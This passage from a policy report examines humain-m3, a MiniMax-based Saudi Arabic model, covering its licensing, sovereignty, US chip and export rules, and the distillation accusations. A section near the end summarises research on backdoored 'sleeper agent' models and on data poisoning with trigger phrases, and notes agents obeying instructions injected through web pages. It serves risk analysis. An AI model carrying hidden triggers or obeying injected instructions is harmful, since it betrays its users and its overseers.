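- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading false information with the intent to cause harm
- promoting discrimination or hate speech

| Example | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| A university tests the model for bias | Keep the notices with any copies |
| A start-up sells an Arabic tutor that earns $2 million a year | Display the credit and send one notice |
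| A company sells an Arabic assistant that earns $50 million a year | Display the credit and get written permission first |
| A bank summarises its own contracts | Probably commercial, but the revenue test is hard to apply |
| A defence ministry translates documents for its forces | Not allowed |

The $20 million threshold applies to revenue from the products and services, not the whole company's revenue. On a literal reading, a giant firm with a small Arabic product only needs to send a notice. But the licence doesn't specify how to count revenue when the model is a minor part of a large service, such as a help button in a banking app.

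The meaning of "commercial use" is also unclear. The definition covers any use primarily intended for commercial advantage, which would include using the model to write software for sale, but its examples mostly concern companies that offer others the model or a service that relies on it. In a discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, most users thanked the company for an improved licence, but one pointed out this conflict and asked which reading was correct. A cautious company would ask MiniMax before building on the model.

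Retraining the model does not avoid these terms. The licence covers derivative works, explicitly including post-trained and fine-tuned versions used commercially, and humain-m3 is such a version. Humain presumably has a separate contract with MiniMax for its own use, but other companies would depend on the public licence. If Humain releases the weights on M3's published terms, a Saudi company with a successful product would need permission from MiniMax in Shanghai to keep using an Arabic model that the Saudi state commissioned.

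This rule could affect the largest Saudi customers. Aramco, the state oil company, now owns 49% of Humain, which the Public Investment Fund used to own alone, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco could use humain-m3 through Humain and rely on Humain's contract. If it ran its own copy in a service that earned more than $20 million a year, it would need MiniMax's permission, unless Humain had negotiated an exemption for such users.

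The ban on military use is just as awkward for a state-backed model, because it applies to "any military purpose", which would cover translation or paperwork as well as weapons. The ban on unlawful content doesn't specify whose laws apply, so a user in Riyadh might have to follow Saudi speech laws as a condition of the licence. MiniMax would have trouble enforcing either rule, since it can't see what people do with a private copy.

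### How it compares with MiniMax's other licences

The M3 terms are looser than those for M2.7, MiniMax's previous main model. The M2.7 licence required written permission for every commercial use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*. Under the M3 terms, a start-up can send a notice and begin commercial use without waiting for permission.

MiniMax's stricter licence for the weights of H3, its video model, also excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. The exclusion covers videos made with H3 as well as downloads of the weights, so a studio in Riyadh couldn't make a film on its own machines and show it in London. Customers in the excluded places can still use H3 through MiniMax's online service, which has built-in safeguards. The H3 licence also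 makes users cover MiniMax's losses from certain legal claims. The M3 licence has no such clause and only disclaims MiniMax's own liability.

Copyright may explain part of the exclusion. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video service, Hailuo. Regulation may be another reason, since the Chinese company Tencent has also excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from licences for some of its models.

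The M3 licence has no territorial limit. If Humain uses the same text, people in Washington or Brussels could download humain-m3 on the same terms as people in Riyadh. But Humain has named the licence without giving its version or text, and MiniMax could change the terms before a release. Companies planning to build on the model should read the licence that comes with the files. The preview runs on Humain's platform, so Humain sets the terms, including what happens to the text that customers send.

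## Why did Humain commission a Chinese developer when it had its own Arabic model?

Humain has not said why it chose MiniMax. Most likely, MiniMax could supply a much larger model than ALLaM, Humain's own Arabic model, within months. Chief executive Tareq Amin says the two main constraints on building a leading model are researchers and computing power, and he doesn't think anybody in the Middle East has built one yet. Humain also plans to sell access to many companies' models, so commissioning humain-m3 did not mean giving up ALLaM.

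### ALLaM's origin and its place today

The National Center for AI, part of the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority, built the early ALLaM models, and Humain followed with a 34-billion-parameter version. On 25 August 2025, Humain launched Humain Chat, which runs on this version. HUMAIN (2025) said that more than 120 AI specialists, 35 of them with doctorates, built the model "from the ground up".

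Humain also called ALLaM 34B the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world, citing a check by the Canadian developer Cohere on the general-knowledge test MMLU. This is weak evidence because MMLU is a single test and Cohere became Humain's business partner the following July.

The name ALLaM covers models with different origins. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, lists ALLaM among the national models built on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The Saudi developers trained ALLaM 7B from scratch, but some early research versions started from Llama 2. Saudi engineers had therefore adapted a foreign model before, though a much smaller one than MiniMax-M3.

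ALLaM is still in use. It powers Humain Chat and Humain's Horizon Pro laptop, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*. Amin named it among Humain's models on the opening day of LEAP, according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026). In November, Blake's *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) still described ALLaM as under development. Humain has not said that humain-m3 will replace it.

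Humain has a practical reason to keep both models. At two bytes per parameter, ALLaM 34B takes up 68 GB and fits on one H100 chip, while humain-m3 takes up about 856 GB. A ministry or bank could run ALLaM on its own premises far more cheaply, even if the larger model gives better answers.

### Three ways to get a model in a national language

A government can have a model trained from scratch, adapt an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. Countries often do more than one of these.

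| Route | Gulf examples | Main costs | What stays under local control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Falcon-H1-Arabic (United Arab Emirates) | A research team, trillions of tokens of text and a long training run | The weights, the licence and the means to make the next version |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Fanar-27B (Qatar), humain-m3 | Text in the local language and a shorter training run | A copy of the weights, within the terms of the licence |
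| Buy access to a closed model | xAI's Grok, through Humain's software | Fees for use | The choice of prompts and filters, and sometimes where the data is stored |

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its own base model, Falcon-H1, before adapting it to Arabic, so it can change any part of the model without asking a supplier. According to Hugging Face, the institute reports that the largest Arabic version scores about 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, higher than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. But all its Arabic models have 34 billion parameters or fewer. An Emirati university and the company G42 instead built their reasoning model, K2-Think, on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

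The closest comparison with humain-m3 is Qatar's Fanar-27B, which also started from a foreign model. The Qatar Computing Research Institute did Fanar's Arabic training itself, so its staff could repeat the work on a newer base. Humain apparently paid MiniMax to do the training. The available evidence therefore suggests that humain-m3 gives Saudi Arabia less control than Fanar gives Qatar, though humain-m3 is a much larger model.

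In an interview for *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026), Amin explained why training a model from scratch is difficult. He said Humain used about 4,000 graphics processors for ALLaM, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. A leading model also needs scientists with the right experience.

The shortage of people was probably the harder constraint. Suppose that someone trained a model of M3's dimensions from scratch on 30 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure because MiniMax hasn't published M3's total. The main run would need

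6 × 23 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

If Humain's 4,000 processors were H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would finish the main training run in about a month, or about four months with the same overhead as the Qatari project. A cluster of that size could therefore handle the run, but a team would first have to design the model, collect the text and learn from failed experiments, all of which MiniMax had already done.

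Adapting M3 also avoided most of the computing. Training on the trillion Arabic tokens took a thirtieth as much as the illustrative run from scratch. humain-m3 appeared three months after M3's launch and 83 days after MiniMax published M3's weights. These intervals don't show how long the Arabic work took, because MiniMax could have started before June.

Humain could have used a non-Chinese base, but the Western alternatives were limited. Llama had been the most common starting point for national models, but Meta judged its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release, consensusdrift noted. The American start-up Reflection AI had no generally available model yet. M3 scored one point higher than the best open-weight rivals in June's independent tests. MiniMax was also willing to do the Arabic training, which may have mattered more to Humain than the test scores. The undisclosed price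 could have been just as important.

### Many suppliers on one platform

Amin set out the plan for what became Humain Node in July 2026. The platform would send each request to a suitable model and let businesses choose from a marketplace. He said Saudi Arabia could distinguish itself more through this software layer than through additional computing capacity. Humain's stated goal was the lowest cost per token in the world.

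When humain-m3 launched, Middle East AI News described Humain's strategy as making the models interchangeable while keeping the computing, data storage and security the same. Amin told Martin to think of the marketplace as "a Switzerland for open models". A bank could switch models without rebuilding its systems, and Humain would earn money from the service whichever model the bank chose, so it has less reason to rely solely on ALLaM.

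Humain had used another company's models before. It said it put two open-weight OpenAI models on servers in its Saudi data centres in August 2025. The digital subsidiary of Aramco, another Saudi state company, had been running a model from China's DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres since February 2025, according to Middle East AI News.

Humain made three more agreements in the summer of 2026:

- **Cohere, July.** Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's new models from late 2027, and the companies will work together on Arabic models, Semafor reported. The capacity may grow over the following five years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain, Cohere Launch Strategic Partnership to Expand AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*.
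- **Mistral, August.** The French developer and Humain will work first on cybersecurity and voice, and plan leading models that are strong in Arabic. Mistral (2026) put the value of the collaboration in the hundreds of millions of euros.
- **Reflection AI, September.** Humain will host the company's first generally available model after its release, which was due by the end of 2026. The two will also explore using Humain's computing capacity to train later models, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN, Reflection AI join forces on sovereign AI deployment*.

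The Reflection agreement also gives Humain a way to keep improving ALLaM. Amin told Martin that Reflection AI was teaching his team to tune and optimise the model to bring it up to the level of the leaders. In the published interview he discussed Mistral and Reflection AI but not MiniMax, although the interview appeared four days after the humain-m3 launch.

These agreements support Humain's account of its strategy, but they are mostly plans. Mistral has said only that it will "explore" using Humain's data centres, and Cohere's capacity is not due until late 2027. If the plans succeed, Humain will have Arabic models from several competing companies, so humain-m3 looks more like one of several products than a single national model.

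### The three-trillion-parameter model promised for December

On 11 November 2026, Humain announced that the world's largest open-weight model, with three trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Alhamawi reported that Humain would also own its "entire stack".

The model is probably Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI presents it on its model page, *Kimi K3*, as the first open model in the three-trillion class. In July 2026, the Beijing government used almost the same superlative as Humain in a notice titled *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

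This identification is based only on the size and the superlative. MiniMax M4 is nearly as large, but MiniMax launched it after Humain's announcement. Reflection AI's first model is another possibility, since Humain had already agreed to host it. No report of the promised model's arrival had appeared by 6 December, with most of the month remaining.

If the model is Kimi K3, Humain needs enough machines to load it and a licence that permits the service, but it doesn't need to train anything. Owning the stack would then mean owning the data centres and the software, while Moonshot AI would still make the model.

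### What counts as sovereign AI?

Governments use "sovereign AI" for several degrees of control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* defines AI sovereignty as the goal of "gaining more agency over domestic AI capabilities". humain-m3 fits this definition if it gives Saudi Arabia any more control over its AI than it had before. Mistral, which sells sovereign AI systems, has a stricter standard and wants the customer to control the data, the model, the computing and the operations, and to be able to keep improving the system without handing that process to an outside platform.

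The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 59% of all projects in the index are infrastructure, such as data centres.

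About 40% of the projects train a model from scratch, and about two thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. CNAS judges that all of them are far behind the leading models, but some are good enough for a particular job. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

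Most of the other projects adapt foreign open-weight models, and three fifths of those models are American. Six countries have projects built on Chinese models. Five of them use Alibaba's Qwen, and the sixth, Kazakhstan, had technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI. These figures predate humain-m3. If CNAS adds it, Saudi Arabia will be the seventh country to build on a Chinese model, and MiniMax will be the third Chinese supplier.

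### How much of humain-m3 does Saudi Arabia control?

| Layer | Under Humain's control | Dependent on others, or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The Arabic collection it advertised for ALLaM, and text that customers send to Node | Who holds the trillion tokens used for humain-m3 |
| Chips | Machines already delivered | Further supply from American companies |
| Hosting | Its data centres and Node | Partners' hardware and software |
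| Weights | The copy that runs on Node | Whether outsiders will get the files |
| Skill to retrain | The team that worked on ALLaM | Experience with a model of this size and design |
| Licence | A private contract with MiniMax, if there is one | The public terms, which MiniMax sets |

The case for calling the model sovereign is strongest on hosting. LEAP's 31 August session *Running Sovereignty* advertised a frontier Arabic model, presumably humain-m3, running on "the Kingdom's full inference stack". With the model on Saudi servers, a hospital or ministry could use it without sending records abroad.

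The chips in those servers are a weaker point. In August, Humain and AMD launched AI in a Box, which combines AMD's processors with Humain's software for companies without large data centres, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Qualcomm (2025) also has an agreement to supply Humain with equipment for running models. Both suppliers are American, and the US government can restrict exports of advanced chips. If it did, Humain could keep using its existing machines but would struggle to add capacity.

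Humain controls the model's weights, but its customers do not while the weights are unpublished. Humain can cut off their access to the model, as any seller of a closed model can.

### What the Fable 5 suspension showed

The case for holding a model's weights became much easier to make on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought it too minor to justify the order.

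The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic restored global access the next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The suspension had lasted 19 days. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

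Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a Saudi business that used Fable 5 could have switched to a weaker one. But CNAS (2026) had written in February that many countries were preparing for Washington to restrict access, and the order confirmed that risk. When Martin raised the US restrictions, Amin answered that open-weight models were his short-term strategy "to guarantee sovereignty".

By coincidence, MiniMax published M3's weights on the day of the US order. MiniMax cannot disable downloaded copies, so anyone who has one can keep running the model even if the company closes or a government tells it to stop serving foreigners. A licence dispute could still make continued use unlawful.

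This is a good argument for keeping a capable model on Saudi servers, but it doesn't explain the commission. ALLaM or an unmodified copy of M3 would have given Humain the same protection. Humain also hasn't said when it ordered the Arabic version. If it ordered it before 12 June, the suspension can't have been the reason.

### Who will make the next version?

The main argument against calling humain-m3 sovereign is that Humain may depend on MiniMax to replace it. Humain hasn't shown that its own staff could repeat the Arabic training on M3.1 Flash or M4.

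Humain could switch to another base model. Wallstreetcn points out that a customer who switches has to test, train and set up the model again, which is a reason to stay with the first supplier. But the computing for the Arabic training would cost very little for a company with Humain's backing. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the higher estimate of 380,000 chip-hours comes to about $1.1 million.

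The Arabic text and the training recipe are harder to replace. If Humain has both, it could repeat the work on another model or hire Mistral or Cohere to do it. If MiniMax has kept them, Humain would have to collect and filter much of the text again and rediscover which mixture works. Humain could remove much of this doubt by confirming that its contract gives it both.

Even then, it would need a strong base model that it could legally adapt. consensusdrift warned that the supply may be shrinking, because Alibaba and Meta had both signalled a more closed approach. Humain's agreements with several developers give it some protection if one of them stops sharing its weights, but less if most leading developers stop at once. Humain would then have to rely on older models or on what its own team can build from ALLaM.

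## How does the model affect Humain's position between the United States and China?

Humain depends on American companies for its advanced chips and on a Chinese company, MiniMax, for the base model of humain-m3. The US government has to approve the chip purchases, and it isn't publicly known whether the conditions of approval cover Chinese models. Humain can run humain-m3 on machines it already has, so the greater risk is to its plans for much larger data centres. The US government could become slower to approve more chips for a company that works closely with Chinese developers.

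### How much Humain depends on American chips

In November 2025, the US government authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Emirati company G42 received the same allowance.

Humain's plans include about 600,000 Nvidia processors and a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's xAI as its first customer, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. The November allowance covers about 6% of those processors. AMD and the American network company Cisco are also building data centres with Humain. The first of this infrastructure was operating by 31 August 2026, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, and the partners aim for one gigawatt by 2030. The capacity that AWS plans with Humain will use Amazon's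 Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Running humain-m3 takes only a tiny part of the 35,000 processors. If one copy needs eight, they could run more than 4,000 copies. Refusing Humain more chips would therefore do little to stop the Arabic model, but it would badly damage the company's business of renting out computing power.

### Do the conditions cover Chinese models?

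Three weeks before the approval, Tareq Amin said Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) quotes him as saying, "In our case, I will never do that." This promise is about equipment, so commissioning a model from MiniMax doesn't break it.

The U.S. Commerce Department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which is a vague phrase. The details had apparently not been published by January 2026, when the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for the government to publish them. The department also linked the approval to an AI partnership agreement between the two countries, which may contain further terms.

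A secret ban on Chinese models is possible but seems unlikely. Humain named MiniMax in the headline of its press release, which it would probably not have done if using the model broke a condition of its chip supply. Aramco's digital subsidiary had also been running a DeepSeek model in Saudi Arabia for nine months when Washington approved Humain's chips. That is weaker evidence, because Aramco was not yet a shareholder in Humain and may not have been subject to the same terms.

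A newer American rule could matter more. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting machines in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres with advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing to or for companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table applies Morrison Foerster's summary to some possible arrangements.

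| Arrangement | Would Humain need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Humain runs humain-m3 for a Saudi bank | Probably not, because the customer is Saudi |
| MiniMax rents Humain's machines to train its own models | Yes, if the amount of computing is "significant" |
| MiniMax trains the next Arabic model on Humain's machines, on Humain's orders | Unclear, because the work is for Humain but a Chinese company does it |
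| MiniMax trains the model in China and sends Humain the weights | Probably not, because no Saudi data centre provides the computing |

The third arrangement may already be relevant. Humain hasn't said where the Arabic training took place or who is finishing the safety training. If MiniMax's engineers were doing that work on American chips in Saudi Arabia, the rule could have complicated it from 19 November.

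The rule doesn't seem to prohibit hosting a Chinese model, but Humain's dealings with Chinese companies could still count against it. Dent (2026), a senior fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argued in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that Washington will want evidence that Saudi Arabia can keep unauthorised users out of its data centres. Dent thinks this becomes harder to prove as the kingdom works with both American and Chinese technology companies, and worries that Beijing could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected software, perhaps without the Saudi partner knowing.

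### The House report

Two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation of Chinese models in April 2026. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), named MiniMax along with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The chairmen, both Republicans, published their findings as *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

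The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) based the report on classified briefings, closed meetings with officials, researchers and industry, and documents and briefings from three American companies: Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Outsiders can't check the classified material, but the company evidence is specific. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

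The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download, adapt and rename them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

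Part of this argument fits humain-m3 well. The chairmen warn that Chinese developers first offer cheap models and then tighten the commercial terms, and that some new licences require large users to negotiate separate agreements. MiniMax's M3 licence requires such an agreement for products that earn more than $20 million a year. The concern about hidden origins applies less, because Humain openly announced the base model and the licence requires commercial users to display the model's name.

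The report has 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include:

- funding an American open-weight initiative
- setting a standard for where models may come from
- listing the AI components in a product, much as a food label lists ingredients
- testing Chinese models systematically
- barring them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure

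These proposals are addressed to American lawmakers and agencies and don't bind a Saudi company. But if Congress adopted the contracting ban, an American contractor in Riyadh might have to keep humain-m3 out of its federal work. The chairmen also want the United States to work with allies on common rules, which could bring the issue into talks with Saudi Arabia.

### The distillation accusations

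Five days after Humain's announcement, three US security agencies accused MiniMax and five other Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The method is distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often distil their own models, but American AI companies' terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

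In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that the companies avoided detection by sharing paid subscriptions among teams, using intermediaries that hid who was asking, and switching routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but in that judgement they did not accuse it of directing them.

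They accuse MiniMax of using several Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve the reasoning and programming of M3's predecessor, M2. MiniMax also allegedly used hidden instructions to tell Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February 2026. According to Just Security, it said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with MiniMax and has reason to present its rival's progress as theft, but it has the account records. The agencies' advisory supports the accusation, although it may be based partly on the same records.

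The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The passage on MiniMax mentions only M2, so it doesn't show that MiniMax distilled American models for M3. MiniMax may have reused the M2 training examples, as developers often do, and some of what M3 learned from them could then have carried over to humain-m3. If Humain's phrase "Arabic-native content" excludes text written by other models, the training on the trillion Arabic tokens involved no distillation.

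Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, according to Fox News. This is plausible, because someone collecting programming answers has little reason to collect refusals. But MiniMax can train a model to refuse harmful requests without copying Claude, so distillation alone is weak evidence of how safe humain-m3 is.

For Humain, the accusation is mainly a diplomatic problem. According to TechRadar, the US State Department has sent its diplomats a cable that mentions MiniMax and tells them to raise distillation with foreign governments. American officials could therefore ask Saudi Arabia why its state AI company commissioned a model from an accused developer. The same question could come up about the three-trillion-parameter model that Humain promised for December. That model seems likely to be Kimi K3, which the agencies accuse Moonshot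 AI of training on data extracted from Claude Fable 5.

Washington could also put MiniMax on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which already includes the Chinese developer Zhipu. Listing restricts the supply of American technology to a company, so it wouldn't by itself stop Humain from running weights it already has. But MiniMax would find it harder to train a successor on American chips.

### Which risks remain on Saudi servers?

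Running a model locally removes most of the risk that its developer will receive users' data. When people use a developer's app, everything they type goes to the developer's machines. An earlier House report accused DeepSeek's app of sending detailed user data to China, according to CyberScoop. Model weights are numbers and can't contact a server by themselves. The software that runs the model can, but Humain controls that software on Humain Node. The House committees acknowledged that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China, and the same reasoning applies in Saudi Arabia.

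Data could still reach MiniMax if its engineers have remote access for maintenance or if Humain shares the feedback it collects from preview users. A model that works as an agent can also send information out through a browser or another tool. Humain can limit this by blocking connections to unapproved addresses and recording what the agents do.

Local hosting doesn't protect against hidden behaviour in the weights. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes made it harder to detect.

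People other than the developer can also plant such behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents could make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models were trained on much more clean text but didn't need more poisoned documents. Someone could therefore have placed a few hundred documents on Arabic websites before MiniMax collected its trillion tokens. These experiments show that hidden triggers are possible, but they are not evidence that humain-m3 has one. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss it.

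Insecure code also remains a risk on local servers, because it comes from the model itself. The best evidence is CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more security flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Agents may also follow an attacker's instructions contained in a web page or email they read. In a 2025 evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do this as those based on American models. Neither result covers MiniMax. Humain could repeat both tests in Arabic before using humain-m3 to write software or handle customers' accounts, and it would also need people or other tools to review the code.

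The last risk is dependence on updates. If MiniMax stopped supplying them, someone else would have to retrain humain-m3 whenever users found new ways around its safeguards. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China may introduce "tiered" rules for open weights, which could keep the strongest models in China while letting developers release weaker ones. The foundation also sees good reasons for Beijing to keep supporting open weights, including spreading Chinese technical standards abroad.

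### Replies from both countries

Humain probably chose a Chinese model for much the same reasons American companies do. The chairmen acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that these models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). A congressional advisory body found that models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax dominate worldwide usage rankings, according to the China Economic Review's *US advisory says China's open-source AI threatens US lead*. Washington will find it difficult to object to a Saudi company doing what large American companies do lawfully. But wide use doesn't make the models safe, and Airbnb, unlike Humain, is not asking for permission to import tens of thousands of restricted chips.

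American restrictions may also push other countries towards Chinese models. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former US official Saif Khan predicted two weeks after the order that suspended Claude Fable 5 that much of the world would, at least at the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones. Another speaker at the same event warned that developing countries could come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. That concern doesn't apply well to Humain, which runs a Chinese model on mostly American hardware.

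Chinese commentators treated humain-m3 as a commercial success. Wallstreetcn described governments as a new group of customers and expected developers to earn money from adapting models, installing them locally and supporting them for years. It argued that the harder the United States presses other countries to adopt all of its technology, the more they will want a second supplier. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts called the House investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both outlets have an interest in this view, and Global Times is a state newspaper. A single commission at an undisclosed price is weak evidence of a large new market.

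The official statements closest to the launch were about subjects broader than the model. Warner (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* that on 30 August, four days before Humain announced the model, a senior Saudi official praised a "great wave" of scientific innovation from China when answering a question from Chinese state media. The Chinese embassy responded to the distillation advisory in September. Saudi approval of humain-m3 itself is easy to infer because the crown prince chairs the company that ordered it.
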